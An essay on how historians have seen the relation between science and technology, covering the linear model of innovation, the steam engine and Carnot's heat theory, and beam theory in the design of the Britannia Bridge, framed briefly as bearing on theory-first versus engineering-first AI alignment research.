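# How science and technology influence each other: historians' accounts, and what they mean for AI alignment research

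## The linear model and the question historians asked

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who plan alignment research disagree about whether theory or engineering should come first. The theory-first camp holds that alignment needs a theory before anyone builds very powerful systems. A typical example of its work is agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on idealized agents that its practitioners hope will support alignment. The engineering-first camp expects understanding to come from building and testing systems. Both camps appeal to history. The engineering-first camp can cite machines that worked long before anyone could explain them, while the theory-first camp can cite machines that nobody could have designed without physics.

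How far such examples carry depends on how science and technology have influenced each other, which historians have debated since the 1960s, mostly through case studies. Professional pride played a part in the debate. McCray recounts in *Science vs. Technology, Redux and Again* that advocates of bringing the history of technology into the History of Science Society were rebuffed in 1957, and a separate society soon followed. Money also played a part, because if technology is applied science, a government that wants technology should pay for science. When historians held a workshop on the subject in 1973, the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight had recently challenged the belief that new applications spring from basic research. The best-known form of that belief is called the linear model of innovation.

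### What the words mean

Historians mostly use "science" for the systematic study of nature. "Technology" covers useful artefacts and processes, and the knowledge people need to make and use them. "Engineering" is the professional work of designing such things and being responsible for whether they work.

These definitions are serviceable, but they have exceptions. In *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, the philosopher Hans Radder (2019) reviews attempts to define science and technology by their aims. If science aims at explanation, then taxonomy is not science. If technology is defined by designing and constructing things, then experimental physicists are technologists much of the time, since they design and build apparatus. Radder finds usefulness to society the most tenable criterion, but it has exceptions too. Between 1947 and 1972, the Philips electronics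 laboratories did research that did not always aim at an immediate application, while public funders often support university science because they expect it to be useful eventually. The alternative, studying whatever people call science, still requires some prior idea of what science is, because an observer at a biomedical institute has to know beforehand that writing articles counts and cleaning the toilets does not. Radder concludes that historians and philosophers need both a provisional definition and empirical study, and should use each to correct the other.

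The meaning of the word "technology" has also changed. Nightingale (2014), in *What is Technology?*, reports that in an archive of 100,000 nineteenth-century documents the word occurs only 34 times before 1840, 31 of them in a single book. It then meant the study or description of a craft. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had no major entry for it until 1974. An essay in The New Atlantis notes that Plato often used *episteme* and *techne*, the supposed Greek ancestors of the distinction between science and technology, interchangeably. A historian who asks how science and technology were related in 1780 is therefore applying a division that people of the time did not make in those terms. One response is to treat the relationship as something that varies from period to period, as the historian Otto Mayr proposed in 1976, according to McCray.

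Nightingale offers one contrast that holds even when science and engineering overlap. Scientists change a theory when it fails to match the world, whereas engineers change a machine when it fails to match the design. Engineering science is hard to classify because it is systematic and often mathematical, like science, but people develop it to design artefacts rather than to explain nature. Much of the historians' disagreement is about whether to count it as science or engineering.

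### From basic research to products

In the linear model, innovation starts with basic research, which scientists do for understanding, with no practical goal in mind. Applied research uses the resulting general knowledge to solve a particular practical problem. Development turns the solution into a working design. Industry then produces it on a large scale, and it spreads through the economy. Each stage depends on the one before it, and later stages don't influence earlier ones.

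The US National Science Foundation stated the linear model plainly in its second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*. The Foundation described a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". It warned that a country that expanded applied work without supporting basic research would end up refining obsolete processes.

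Writers usually trace the linear model to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American scientific research during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the government should support research in peacetime. Bush (1945) answered in *Science—the Endless Frontier* that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress". He called it scientific capital, the fund from which practical applications must be drawn. New products rest on new principles, he wrote, and those come from research "in the purest realms of science". He argued that nobody could predict which investigations would produce useful results, but that some fraction of them certainly would. Spending, however, was shifting towards applied research. In 1930 industry and government, whose research was almost entirely applied, spent six times as much on research as the universities and research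 institutes, and by 1940 nearly ten times as much. Bush wanted a federal programme that would start at about $10 million a year and might rise to $50 million.

Bush hedged more than his reputation suggests, however, and he did not set out a chain of stages from laboratory to market. He wrote that science could serve the nation "only as a member of a team", that general knowledge might not give a complete answer to any one practical problem, and that some small firms never received any benefit from basic research. He said penicillin reached the troops quickly because the government coordinated its development.

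In one of the report's appendices, a committee under the geographer Isaiah Bowman divided research into pure research, background research (maps, physical constants, standards for drugs) and applied research and development, and warned that the boundaries were "by no means clear-cut". The committee observed that much background research arises as a by-product of applied work or development and then supplies data to pure science, which is the reverse of the direction in the linear model. Yet it also asserted that the automobile, the airplane and radio were all based on fundamental discoveries made in nineteenth-century Europe, and it trusted the ordinary course of industry to turn most scientific advances into products. These mixed statements help explain why, as Backhouse and Maas note, historians have disputed whether the report affirmed the linear model at all. The report clearly holds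 that technology draws on prior science, but it does not set out the linear model's sequence.

The historian Benoît Godin argues in *The Linear model of innovation* (2006) that three groups built the model over several decades. Natural scientists, in universities and in industry, argued that applied research depends on basic research. Business school researchers, who studied how firms manage their laboratories, added development to the sequence, and economists added production and diffusion. In Godin's account, the model lasted because statisticians asked organisations, in official surveys, to sort their research spending into basic research, applied research and development, and policymakers kept thinking in the categories for which they had numbers.

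In *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, Godin (2009) attributes the earliest full version he found of the linear model to Maurice Holland, who ran the engineering and industrial research division of the US National Research Council. Holland's version was commercial. In 1928 he described a "research cycle", a series of steps from basic research to the sale of an invention, to persuade more companies to build laboratories. He told bankers that they would soon judge a borrower by its research policy. During the Depression he surveyed 1,600 corporations about their research spending, and 231 replied. The figures showed a decline, but he presented them as proof of industry's faith in research. Bush chaired Holland's division from 1936 to 1940. The economist W. Rupert Maclaurin, who was secretary of the Bowman committee, later brought the model into the academic study of innovation. *Research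 or development*, a history of the two categories, dates Maclaurin's version to 1949.

The linear model has its origins in advocacy, which is a reason to examine the evidence for it closely, but not to think it false.

### Three claims in one

People who argue about the linear model, for or against, tend to run together three claims:

- Timing: science comes first and the technology later.
- Source: the knowledge in the technology came from science.
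- Funding: paying for science is the best way to get technology.

The linear model can be right about the timing and wrong about the source. A relevant theory may already exist when a builder starts work, but the builder may rely on craft experience and never consult it. The reverse happens when a firm already sells a product, runs into trouble with it, and investigates the trouble scientifically. The British historian David Edgerton (2008) points out that industrial firms, not universities, pioneered the scientific study of photography, metallurgy and semiconductors. In these cases the science grew up around an existing practice.

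The funding claim can fail even where the other two hold, as Bush's own example shows. In his account, nineteenth-century America made great technical advances by building on European discoveries it had not paid for. His argument for federal funding therefore also depended on the premises that the war had ruined Europe as a source of knowledge and that industry would neglect research with no commercial return.

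The strongest form of the claim about source is the applied-science view, which holds that technological knowledge is scientific knowledge put to use. The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge defended it in *Technology as Applied Science* (1966). As Radder explains the argument, people can use the same theories and methods for two goals. Using them to increase knowledge is pure science, and using them to increase welfare or power is applied science, or technology. The study of cells is pure science, for example, while cancer research is applied science. Scientific laws give technologists rules to follow. If science establishes that B follows whenever A occurs, technologists have a rule that they can get B by bringing about A. The law justifies the rule, but the rule can never justify the law, because it may work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

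Bunge's example is the telescope. Its makers rely heavily on geometrical optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines and which wave optics has shown to be false. They also need skill in grinding lenses, which no theory supplies. A good telescope is therefore no evidence that the optics used to make it is true. This point about evidence seems right, but the example also counts against the view it is supposed to support, because knowing how to grind lenses and judging that a false theory is accurate enough for the job are not applications of a law of nature.

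### Criticism and defence

Historians first questioned the linear model's claim that science comes before technology. Radder lists the standard counterexamples, including steam engines, water-power devices, mechanical clocks and metallurgical techniques, all of which owed important advances to people working independently of scientific theory. Nightingale adds the Wright brothers and a less familiar case from medicine, which shows that people can know how to produce an effect without knowing how it comes about. In the 1950s doctors used xenon as a general anaesthetic, although chemists believed the gas was chemically inert and nobody understood how consciousness is lost. An explanation began to emerge about fifty years later.

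Radder considers two replies open to Bunge's defenders. The first is that most of the counterexamples are old, so they may limit the view's scope without refuting it for modern industry. The second is to define technology as science-based practice, so that Roman engineering and medieval agriculture count as crafts. No case study could then refute the view, but it would no longer explain how useful devices come into being. On a looser reading, technology may apply the *method* of science and not its theories, so systematic experiment on a device that nobody understands would count as applied science. This reading avoids many of the counterexamples, but it leaves little for an engineering-first historian to disagree with.

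The old cases don't support the critics' view as neatly as the critics would have liked. In *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology*, Klein (2015) points to the historian Margaret Jacob, who used new archival sources to argue that English engineers of the Industrial Revolution knew the natural science of their day and drew on it heavily.

A separate criticism is that technology doesn't get all its knowledge from science. Klein reports that the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg saw technology as a field of knowledge in its own right, one that gives pure research its instruments and much of its agenda. Drawing on Rosenberg, Nightingale cites solid-state physics, which expanded after the invention of the transistor because industrial applications kept turning up phenomena that needed explaining. On funding, he cites the finding that basic research in post-war Britain, Germany and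 Japan followed technical performance instead of leading it. This is only suggestive, since a country whose industry is doing well can afford more science. Nightingale also blames engineers for the view that technology is applied science, which he says they deliberately promoted in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to gain some of scientists' prestige.

In 1991, Rosenberg wrote that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022).

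Edgerton's answer is that the linear model hardly existed. In his 2004 essay "'The linear model' did not exist", he argues that scholars of innovation built the model up themselves as something to argue against. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, he remarks that no academic would want to be seen advocating it, yet the histories academics write are full of pure research leading to innovation and growth. Hudson's *Linear model of innovation* reproduces a passage with a similar complaint, that clear statements of the model are hard to find and that its supporters were never as committed as the polemics imply.

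Edgerton is probably right about scholars, but he goes too far about officials and industrialists. The National Science Foundation's annual report clearly states the linear model, and Holland spent years promoting it to businessmen. Willis Whitney of General Electric went further than either in 1934, when he called "discovery first and utilization after" the oldest thing in human history, a line Godin uses as an epigraph.

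*In Defence of the Linear Model*, by the economists Margherita Balconi, Stefano Brusoni and Luigi Orsenigo (2008), complains that the model's critics rarely define it and that much of what they attack is a straw man. The published version (2010) argues that the model leads to policy recommendations only with added assumptions. The model's history supports this, since Holland used the sequence to get companies to pay for research and the National Science Foundation used it to defend public spending on science. The economists also argue that a refined version of the model can absorb many of the criticisms. But a model that allows for feedback from later stages, and for practice that runs ahead of theory, gives much less guidance about where to begin, even though it is easier to defend.

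Historians have mostly used case studies to argue for or against one of four positions. On the applied-science view, scientific understanding comes first and technology puts it to use. On the independence view, technology is a separate body of knowledge with its own methods, and it can advance without help from science. On the interaction view, which Derek de Solla Price illustrated with the image of two dancing partners, science and technology are distinct but influence each other in ways that vary by period and field. Followers of the sociologist Bruno Latour see no real boundary between the two, only "technoscience", and so think it is a mistake to ask which came first.

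## The steam engine and the science of heat

The steam engine is the usual counterexample to the view that technology is applied science. Engineers built and improved steam engines for about 150 years before physicists had a sound theory of how heat produces work. The physicists who developed that theory were partly trying to understand the engine. But the science of air pressure came before the engine, and the first builders relied on it.

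### Engines worked by the atmosphere

In the seventeenth century Evangelista Torricelli, Blaise Pascal, Robert Boyle and others established that air has weight and pushes on any surface with a vacuum behind it. Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, counts this among the findings that led to the engine, along with the fact that steam leaves a vacuum when it condenses in a closed vessel. Thomas Savery used both in the pump he patented in 1698. He filled a vessel with steam, then poured cold water over the outside to condense it. The atmosphere pushed water from the mine up a pipe into the vessel, and fresh steam under pressure then drove the water out through a second pipe. Carr calculates from a 1774 test that a Savery pump used about 0.8 per cent of the energy in its coal to lift water.

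In 1690 Denis Papin had tried a piston. He boiled water in a cylinder to raise the piston, latched it in place, let the steam condense and released the latch, and the atmosphere drove the piston down. He could not find a workshop that could make large cylinders. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical piston engine in 1712. Steam filled the cylinder while the piston rose, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, pulling on a beam that worked a pump. Newcomen's engines were no more efficient than Savery's, at about 0.8 per cent, but they were more reliable and could drain much deeper mines.

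It is uncertain whether Newcomen knew of Papin's experiment. But the steam in Newcomen's engine did almost no pushing. It condensed to leave a vacuum, and it is hard to see why anyone would design such a machine without knowing that the atmosphere would push the piston.

The next gains came from measurement and needed no theory of heat. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton worked out the performance of fifteen engines at Newcastle. According to Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), they raised an average of 5.59 million pounds of water one foot for each bushel of coal, a figure engineers later called an engine's "duty". The duties ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million. Smeaton studied how cylinder width, stroke and pressure affected duty. This was an early use of parameter variation, in which an engineer systematically changes a device's features and measures the results.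 His engine at Long Benton reached 9.45 million in 1774, an efficiency of about 1.4 per cent. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) recounts that another, at Chacewater, produced 72 horsepower, where the engines it replaced had produced 60 between them, and used roughly 60 per cent as much coal.

### Did Joseph Black give Watt the condenser?

James Watt, an instrument maker, was repairing a model Newcomen engine at the college in Glasgow when he saw why it wasted so much steam. The jet of cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. In 1765 he designed the condenser, a separate vessel where the steam condensed after leaving the cylinder. The cylinder could then stay hot while the condenser stayed cold.

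Carr gives one Watt engine of 1792 a duty of 33 million, or an efficiency of 4.7 per cent, but that engine was probably exceptional. Pole gives an average duty of 19.6 million, closer to 3 per cent, for seventeen Watt engines working in Cornwall in 1793. He thought the best well-recorded engine of Watt's time had a duty of 27 million.

Joseph Black, who taught chemistry at Glasgow, had discovered latent heat. Water absorbs this heat as it boils, without getting any hotter, and releases it when the steam condenses. Black said in his lectures that his work on vapours had contributed to the public good by suggesting the improvement to Watt. John Robison, who edited the lectures in 1803, went further and called Watt a pupil of Black's. If they were right, the most important improvement in the engine's history was an application of science.

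In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, Watt denied that his improvements came from Black's theory of latent heat. He said he had never attended Black's lectures. Before he heard of latent heat, he had measured the volume of steam, the steam used per stroke and the cold water needed to condense it. He was puzzled that so little steam could heat so much water, and Black explained why. The theory helped him calculate how much cold water an engine needed, but it "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made in the engine". He said they came from two facts. Steam condenses on cold bodies, as anyone with a still knew, so the cylinder had to be hot to save steam. Water in a vacuum boils at under 100 °F, so a cylinder with warm water in it cannot hold a good vacuum and had to be cold to give full power.

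Watt was not a neutral witness, since his reputation was at stake, and Black's statements support both sides. Watt quotes a testimonial from a patent trial in 1796–7 in which Black named Watt the "sole inventor", but Black wrote it to help a friend win a lawsuit. The physics is better evidence, and it favours Watt. A separate condenser saves the heat that would otherwise go into rewarming the cylinder, and this depends on how much heat the metal holds. It does not save the latent heat, which is still lost to the cooling water.

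Black's circle also studied that quantity, the capacity for heat. *Black, Joseph* names William Irvine as Black's collaborator on it, and Watt had measured it himself for iron, copper and wood. The fact about boiling in a vacuum came from experiments by William Cullen, Black's teacher. According to the philosopher William Whewell, Robison had drawn Watt's attention to the steam engine in 1759. Whewell also thought that many of Watt's improvements depended on the laws governing heat in steam. Watt's denial is therefore probably right about latent heat, but he owed a good deal to the facts and habits of measurement of the chemists around him.

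### High pressure in Cornwall

Watt rarely used steam at more than about 7 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, because boilers and seals were unreliable at higher pressures. After his patent expired in 1800, Cornish engineers raised the pressure and used the steam "expansively", shutting the valve partway through the stroke so that the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. Arthur Woolf passed steam from a small cylinder into a larger one, where it expanded further.

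Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, explains how Cornish engineers improved their engines without knowing why the changes saved fuel. Cornwall had to import its coal from Wales, so mine owners cared about efficiency. From 1811 they paid for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design and duty (fuel efficiency) of the county's pumping engines. Engineers could see which designs did best and copy them. Most investors held shares in several mines, so they gained from improvements anywhere in the district. The mines hired engineers job by job, and engineers used good figures to advertise themselves. Few took out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent in the following four decades, when its engines were the best in the world.

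The percentages below for the Savery, Newcomen and Smeaton engines and for the 1792 Watt engine come from Carr. The others are calculated from reported duties using his energy value for coal, and they are too high if the Welsh coal had a higher energy value than he assumes.

| Engine | Duty (million foot-pounds per bushel) | Coal energy turned into lifted water |
|---|---|---|
| Savery, tested 1774 | about 5 | 0.8% |
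| Newcomen, average of fifteen, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.8% |
| Newcomen type improved by Smeaton, 1774 | 9.5 | 1.4% |
| Watt, average of seventeen, 1793 | 19.6 | about 3% |
| Watt, one engine, 1792 | 33 | 4.7% |
| Good Cornish engines, average, 1840s | 55 | about 7% |
| Taylor's engine, United Mines, 1840 | 98 | about 12% |
| Fowey Consols, short trial | 125 | about 16% |

Many engineers outside Cornwall refused to believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 one of them, G. H. Palmer, told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the reports must be wrong. He had calculated that no steam engine could exceed 44 million, based on the theory that heat is a weightless fluid, called caloric, which nothing can create or destroy. Two years later Taylor's engine ran for months at more than twice that figure. Palmer's error fits a pattern that Joel Mokyr, quoted by Klein, found in the work of Nathan Rosenberg. Scientists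 repeatedly had to admit that engineers had done what the scientists had declared impossible.

### Carnot's limit

The French military engineer Sadi Carnot also believed in caloric. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), he credited Savery, Newcomen, Smeaton, Watt, Woolf and Richard Trevithick with creating the steam engine, but complained that its theory was "very little understood" and that people were still improving it "almost by chance". He asked whether there was a limit to how much work a given amount of heat could produce, and whether some other fluid would work better than steam.

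Carnot's argument starts with an ideal engine that can run in either direction. Running forwards, it produces work as it carries heat from a furnace to a cold body. The same amount of work can drive it backwards and return the heat to the furnace. Suppose another engine got more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures. Part of its output could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat, and the rest would be work produced without using up any heat. Carnot ruled this out as perpetual motion. So no engine can do better than the ideal one, whatever fluid it uses, and the most work that a given amount of heat can produce depends only on the two temperatures. He compared heat to a waterfall, whose power depends on the quantity of water and the height of the drop.

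An engine reaches the maximum only if heat never passes directly from a hot body to a cooler one without doing work. Carnot concluded that designers should make the fluid as hot as possible, cool it as far as possible, and let it cool by expanding. These rules explained what the Cornish engineers were finding by trial. High pressure saves fuel because steam at high pressure is hotter, and expansion saves fuel because it uses the drop in temperature instead of wasting it. Carnot also saw that engines still had much room to improve, since burning coal could provide a drop of over 1,000 °C, but even an engine at six atmospheres used only the 120 degrees between its boiler at 160 °C and its condenser at 40 °C.

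Carnot rightly suspected that his theory of heat was unsound. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s indicated that heat and work can be converted into each other, so an engine must use up some of the heat that enters it. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) in 1851 accepted this and kept Carnot's limit. They replaced his premise with what is now the second law of thermodynamics, that heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes. The limit follows because an engine more efficient than the ideal one could run the ideal one in reverse and so move heat from cold to hot with no other effect, which would violate the second law.

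An engine takes in heat Qh at absolute temperature Th, gives out heat Qc at Tc, and turns the difference into work. For an ideal engine, Qc/Qh equals Tc/Th, so the largest fraction of Qh that can become work is 1 − Tc/Th. For a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 303 K (30 °C), that fraction is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent.

Those are roughly the temperatures of a Watt engine, which achieved 3 to 5 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Watt engine's figure also reflects heat lost up the chimney and friction in the pump. In an 1849 paper, printed with Carnot's essay in Project Gutenberg's *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, Thomson excluded the chimney loss by counting only the heat that reached the steam. He found that the Fowey Consols engine had performed 57.5 per cent of its theoretical duty, the average good Cornish engine about 25 per cent, and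 common Lancashire engines about 9 per cent. He was still using the caloric theory. By the modern formula, the Fowey Consols engine turned about 18 per cent of its heat into work, against a limit of 27 per cent.

Trials could show that one engine was better than another, but not how far either was from the best possible. Pole reports that Watt inspected the engine with a duty of 27 million, pronounced it perfect and said that no further improvement could be expected. Duty then rose four- or fivefold in under half a century. The formula let an engineer distinguish two reasons for poor performance. Either the engine made poor use of the temperature drop between boiler and condenser, and needed better expansion and insulation, or the drop was too small, and only a hotter boiler or a colder condenser would help. The formula also showed that using another fluid, such as alcohol vapour, could not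 raise the limit for given temperatures.

Nobody could learn from it how to make a boiler that would survive the pressure, or which kind of engine would come closest to the limit in practice. Steam engines remained dominant, although Thomson thought a perfect air engine would be much more valuable than a perfect steam engine, since air can be made very hot without such high pressure. He added that nobody knew which would get nearer to perfection.

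### What historians have made of the case

The most quoted verdict is that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. Writers credit it to the Harvard physiologist Lawrence Henderson, often with the date 1917, but Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* found no source for the date and traced the line in print only as far back as Charles Gillispie's *The Edge of Objectivity* (1960). James Conant had given a version in 1951, recalling that Henderson was fond of saying it about the period before 1850. Limiting the remark to that period makes it easier to defend. The remark is right about the engines of that time if "science" means thermodynamics, but it leaves out the engines' debt to the study of air pressure.

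A. E. Musson and Eric Robinson argued in 1969 that British industrialists were in close touch with science through lectures, societies and friendships, and that Watt was typical of them. A. Rupert Hall doubted that this contact had much effect on industry. A manufacturer could attend lectures on Newton without using anything he heard there, and Hall found few machines whose design depended on a scientific theory. Watt's case offers some support for both views, since the failure of the latent heat story favors Hall's and the measurements favor Musson and Robinson's. Donald Cardwell's *From Watt to Clausius* (1971) traced the influence the other way, arguing that thermodynamics grew out of the engineering of steam and water power.

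The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers a way to describe this exchange without deciding who counts as a scientist. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of what is so, such as the fact that air has weight. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as how to run a Newcomen engine. Mokyr's early version of the idea, in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (1998), counted any belief about nature that anyone holds as propositional knowledge, even false theories and superstitions. People use such beliefs to devise techniques, and techniques in turn add to what people know about nature, as telescopes did for astronomy and early steam engines did for physics.

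Mokyr argues that a technique can exist with almost no understanding behind it, but that progress then soon stalls because nobody knows what to try next. Econlib gives the example of the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed by tinkering. On Mokyr's account, growth became continuous only when knowledge of techniques and knowledge of why they work kept improving each other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) cites the steam engine as a typical example. Mokyr received half of that year's economics Nobel, and *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarises his finding that innovations follow one another in a self-generating process only if people have scientific explanations of why they work.

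One difficulty is the breadth of the first category. If it includes superstitions, every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, and the claim has content only if there is a way to measure how much understanding is enough. Robert Allen objects on different grounds. He explains the British inventions mainly by high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace labour with machines. Prices clearly affected how engines developed. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, pursued efficiency, while coal mines kept using Newcomen engines long after Watt's engine appeared because the mines had waste coal to burn.

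The Cornish engines are also hard to explain on Mokyr's account. Nuvolari's figures show duty rising quickly from 1811 to about 1846, with shared data driving the kind of improvement that Mokyr attributes to theory. Progress then slowed, as Mokyr would predict for a technique that nobody fully understood. But it slowed just as Clausius and Thomson were supplying the explanation, and Cornish pumping engines did not return to their earlier rate of improvement once that explanation was available.

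## Strength of materials and the Britannia Bridge

Thermodynamics came too late to help engineers design the engines that prompted it, whereas the correct formula for beams was in print for more than a century before builders could do much with it.

### Three answers to Galileo's problem

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo considered a beam with one end built into a wall and a weight hanging from the other. The weight's turning effect at the wall, called the bending moment, equals the weight multiplied by its distance from the wall. The beam breaks when this moment exceeds what the material at the wall can resist. Suppose the beam is b wide and h deep, and its material tears when the stress (force per unit area) reaches σ.

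Galileo assumed that the beam pivots on its lower edge as it breaks, and that every fibre above that edge pulls with the full strength σ. Together the fibres exert a force of σbh at an average distance of h/2 from the pivot, so the breaking moment is σbh × h/2 = σbh²/2.

Later in the century the French physicist Edme Mariotte reasoned that fibres stretch before they break, and that those furthest from the pivot stretch most. If the stress is proportional to the stretch, it rises from zero at the lower edge to σ at the upper edge. The average stress is then σ/2 and the total force is σbh/2, acting two-thirds of the way up, so the breaking moment falls to σbh²/3.

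Both men assumed that the whole depth of the beam was in tension. But the horizontal forces at the wall have to cancel, so part of the beam must push as hard as the rest pulls. In an elastic beam, the upper half stretches, the lower half shortens, and a layer in the middle, the neutral axis, keeps its length. The stress runs from σ in tension at the top, through zero at the neutral axis, to σ in compression at the bottom. Each half has an area of bh/2 and an average stress of σ/2, so the force on it is σbh/4. The two forces act 2h/3 apart, so the moment is σbh/4 × 2h/3 = σbh²/6. Antoine Parent published this result in 1713, but it had little impact, according to *The history of the theory of beam bending* (2008).

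Galileo's figure is therefore about three times too high, as Kiel University's *Galileo Galilei* points out. A builder who measured σ by pulling a rod apart, and then used Galileo's formula to choose a beam, would expect the beam to carry three times the load it could actually carry. To carry the expected load, the beam would have to be three times as wide, or about 1.7 times as deep. The error matters less if the builder starts by breaking a beam, because all three formulas make strength proportional to bh², and he could use any of them to work out the strength of a larger beam from that test.

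### From breaking loads to working loads

Parent's mathematics was correct, but it did not improve predictions. Jacques Heyman, quoted in *The history of the theory of beam bending*, writes that none of the three coefficients agreed with tests. One half came closer for stone and one third for wood, while one sixth seemed useless for predicting fracture. This was because σbh²/6 assumes that stress stays proportional to stretch, which stops being true of many materials before they break. When the French military engineer Charles-Augustin de Coulomb reworked the theory in 1773, he treated stone and wood separately.

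Claude-Louis Navier made the formula useful by working out the stress in a beam under its ordinary load, instead of the load that would break it. He published this method in 1826, in his lectures for engineering students in Paris. Ordinary stresses are low enough for the elastic formula to be accurate. The designer picks an allowable stress well below the breaking stress, puts it in the formula in place of σ, and solves for the size of the beam. The ratio of the breaking stress to the allowable stress is the factor of safety, which covers flaws in the material, unexpected loads and mistakes in the theory. A builder who aimed for a factor of four but used Galileo's coefficient would have had an actual factor of only about 4/3.

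Designers also needed values of σ for the materials they could buy. Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics*, a British textbook of 1858, covered working stress and factors of safety and ended with tables of the resistance of materials to stretching, shearing, crushing and "breaking across". The values for "breaking across" come from beams broken in bending, so they already account for the mismatch that Heyman describes.

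### A railway inside a beam

In the 1840s the Chester and Holyhead Railway, part of the route from London to Dublin, had to cross the Menai Strait between mainland Wales and Anglesey. Its engineer, Robert Stephenson, proposed two cast-iron arches, but the Admiralty refused them because they would obstruct ships. Suspension bridges were too flexible for trains. Stephenson had already replaced one near Stockton whose roadway rose and fell in waves under traffic.

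Stephenson decided on a wrought-iron tube big enough for trains to run through. Clark, the resident engineer, wrote in *The Britannia and Conway Tubular Bridges* (1850) that Stephenson first wanted the tube only to stiffen the roadway of a suspension bridge, then began to think of it as a beam that might need some help from the chains. The main spans would be about 450 feet, and Stephenson's nearest precedent was an unused design for a 50-foot road bridge.

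In April 1845 he consulted William Fairbairn, an engineer with an ironworks at Millwall in London. Over the following months Fairbairn loaded tubes at the middle until they failed. Pole, in *Life of Sir William Fairbairn*, counts nine cylindrical tubes, five elliptical and ten rectangular, mostly between 17 and 30 feet long. The cylindrical and elliptical tubes lost their shape, and the rectangular ones did better.

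Fairbairn's first rectangular tubes had their thickest plates at the bottom, as was usual for cast-iron beams. Cast iron is weak in tension, and Clark notes that a cast-iron beam needed about six times as much metal in its lower flange as in its upper one. The new tubes failed at the top, where the thin plates buckled under compression. One tube, 9.6 inches square, had a plate about twice as thick as the plate opposite. It failed at 3,788 pounds with the thin plate on top, but carried 7,148 pounds after Fairbairn turned it over.

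### Hodgkinson's variable constant

Fairbairn had no formula he trusted for scaling these results up, so he called in the mathematician Eaton Hodgkinson, the leading authority on the strength of iron beams. Hodgkinson started from the elastic theory. For a rectangular tube supported at both ends and loaded in the middle, it gives the stress f in the top and bottom plates as

f = 3Wld / 2(bd³ − b′d′³)

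where W is the load, l the span, b and d the outer width and depth, and b′ and d′ the inner ones. If strength depended only on the iron, f at failure would be the same for every tube. Hodgkinson tested tubes of three sizes, all in the same proportions except for the thickness of their plates. The ratios in the third column are calculated from his dimensions.

| Tube (depth × width, inches) | Plate thickness (inches) | Width ÷ thickness | Stress at failure (tons per square inch) |
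|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 16 | 0.525 | 30 | 19.17 |
| 6 × 4 | 0.132 | 30 | 23.17 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.06 | 33 | 24.56 |
| 24 × 16 | 0.272 | 59 | 14.47 |
| 6 × 4 | 0.065 | 62 | 15.31 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.03 | 67 | 13.42 |
| 24 × 16 | 0.124 | 129 | 7.74 |

The stress a tube could stand depended mainly on how thin its plates were relative to their width, and much less on the tube's size. Clark called the resistance of plates to buckling "a new fact altogether", which none of the formulas then in use included. Hodgkinson concluded that only experiment could supply f, and that once it was known, the rest could be calculated from the accepted theory.

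He tried this on the large tube with 0.272-inch plates, which had failed at the top under 22.75 tons. He calculated how thick its top should be and had the weak plate replaced. The repaired tube carried 32.53 tons, and its top and bottom gave way together, so neither contained wasted metal.

Fairbairn had meanwhile found another way to strengthen the top. In October 1845 he tested a tube with a corrugated top that formed two hollow channels, and it held 22,469 pounds. This led to a top made of a row of rectangular cells. The cells divide one wide plate into several narrow ones, and Hodgkinson's figures help explain why this makes the top stronger. The large model that followed had cells about 6 inches across and plates about 0.15 inch thick, a width-to-thickness ratio of about 40, which is near the strong end of the table.

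### The large model

By February 1846 Hodgkinson had used his formula to calculate that a plain tube 450 feet long, with one-inch plates, could bear 747 tons at the centre beyond its own weight. Stephenson thought the margin too small. Hodgkinson recommended keeping suspension chains as a support, while Fairbairn was confident that a well-proportioned tube would not need them.

Stephenson ordered a model one-sixth the size of the bridge, with 75 feet between its supports. The engineers loaded it until it broke, strengthened the part that had failed, and tested it again.

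| Trial | Change to the model | Breaking load at the centre (tons) | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1846 | – | 35.5 | Bottom tore |
| July 1846 | Thicker bottom | 43.4 | Sides buckled |
| September 1846 | Iron uprights along the sides | 56.3 | Bottom tore |
| October 1846 | Thicker bottom | 66.1 | Bottom tore |
| December 1846 | Thicker bottom | 68.6 | Bottom tore, beyond the thickened part |
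| April 1847 | Thick bottom extended | 86.2 | Top crushed |

The final model was 2.4 times as strong as the first, with 22 per cent more iron between the supports. The engineers used parameter variation, but theory kept the number of trials small. They knew that the top was in compression and the bottom in tension, and could calculate how much metal to add when the bottom tore.

They had also drawn wrong conclusions from the small tubes. They were so worried about buckling that they put nearly three times as much metal in the top of the first large model as in the bottom, far more than the top needed. The sides, which had caused little trouble in the small tubes, turned out to need careful stiffening.

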